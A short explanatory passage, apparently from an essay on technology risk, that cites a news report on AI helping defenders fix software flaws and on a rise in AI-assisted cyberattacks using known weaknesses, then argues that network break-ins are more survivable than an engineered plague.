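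AI helps defenders find and fix software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but Martin reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Ordinary security measures might have stopped many of these attacks.

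An intruder who breaks into a company's network can steal data or halt production, but the owners still have their land and buildings. They can also keep copies of their data offline and separate their systems so that one break-in does not reach them all. Human holdings could therefore survive many break-ins. A defence against an engineered plague would have to be far more reliable, and tests on computer networks are little help in judging whether anyone could build such a defence.
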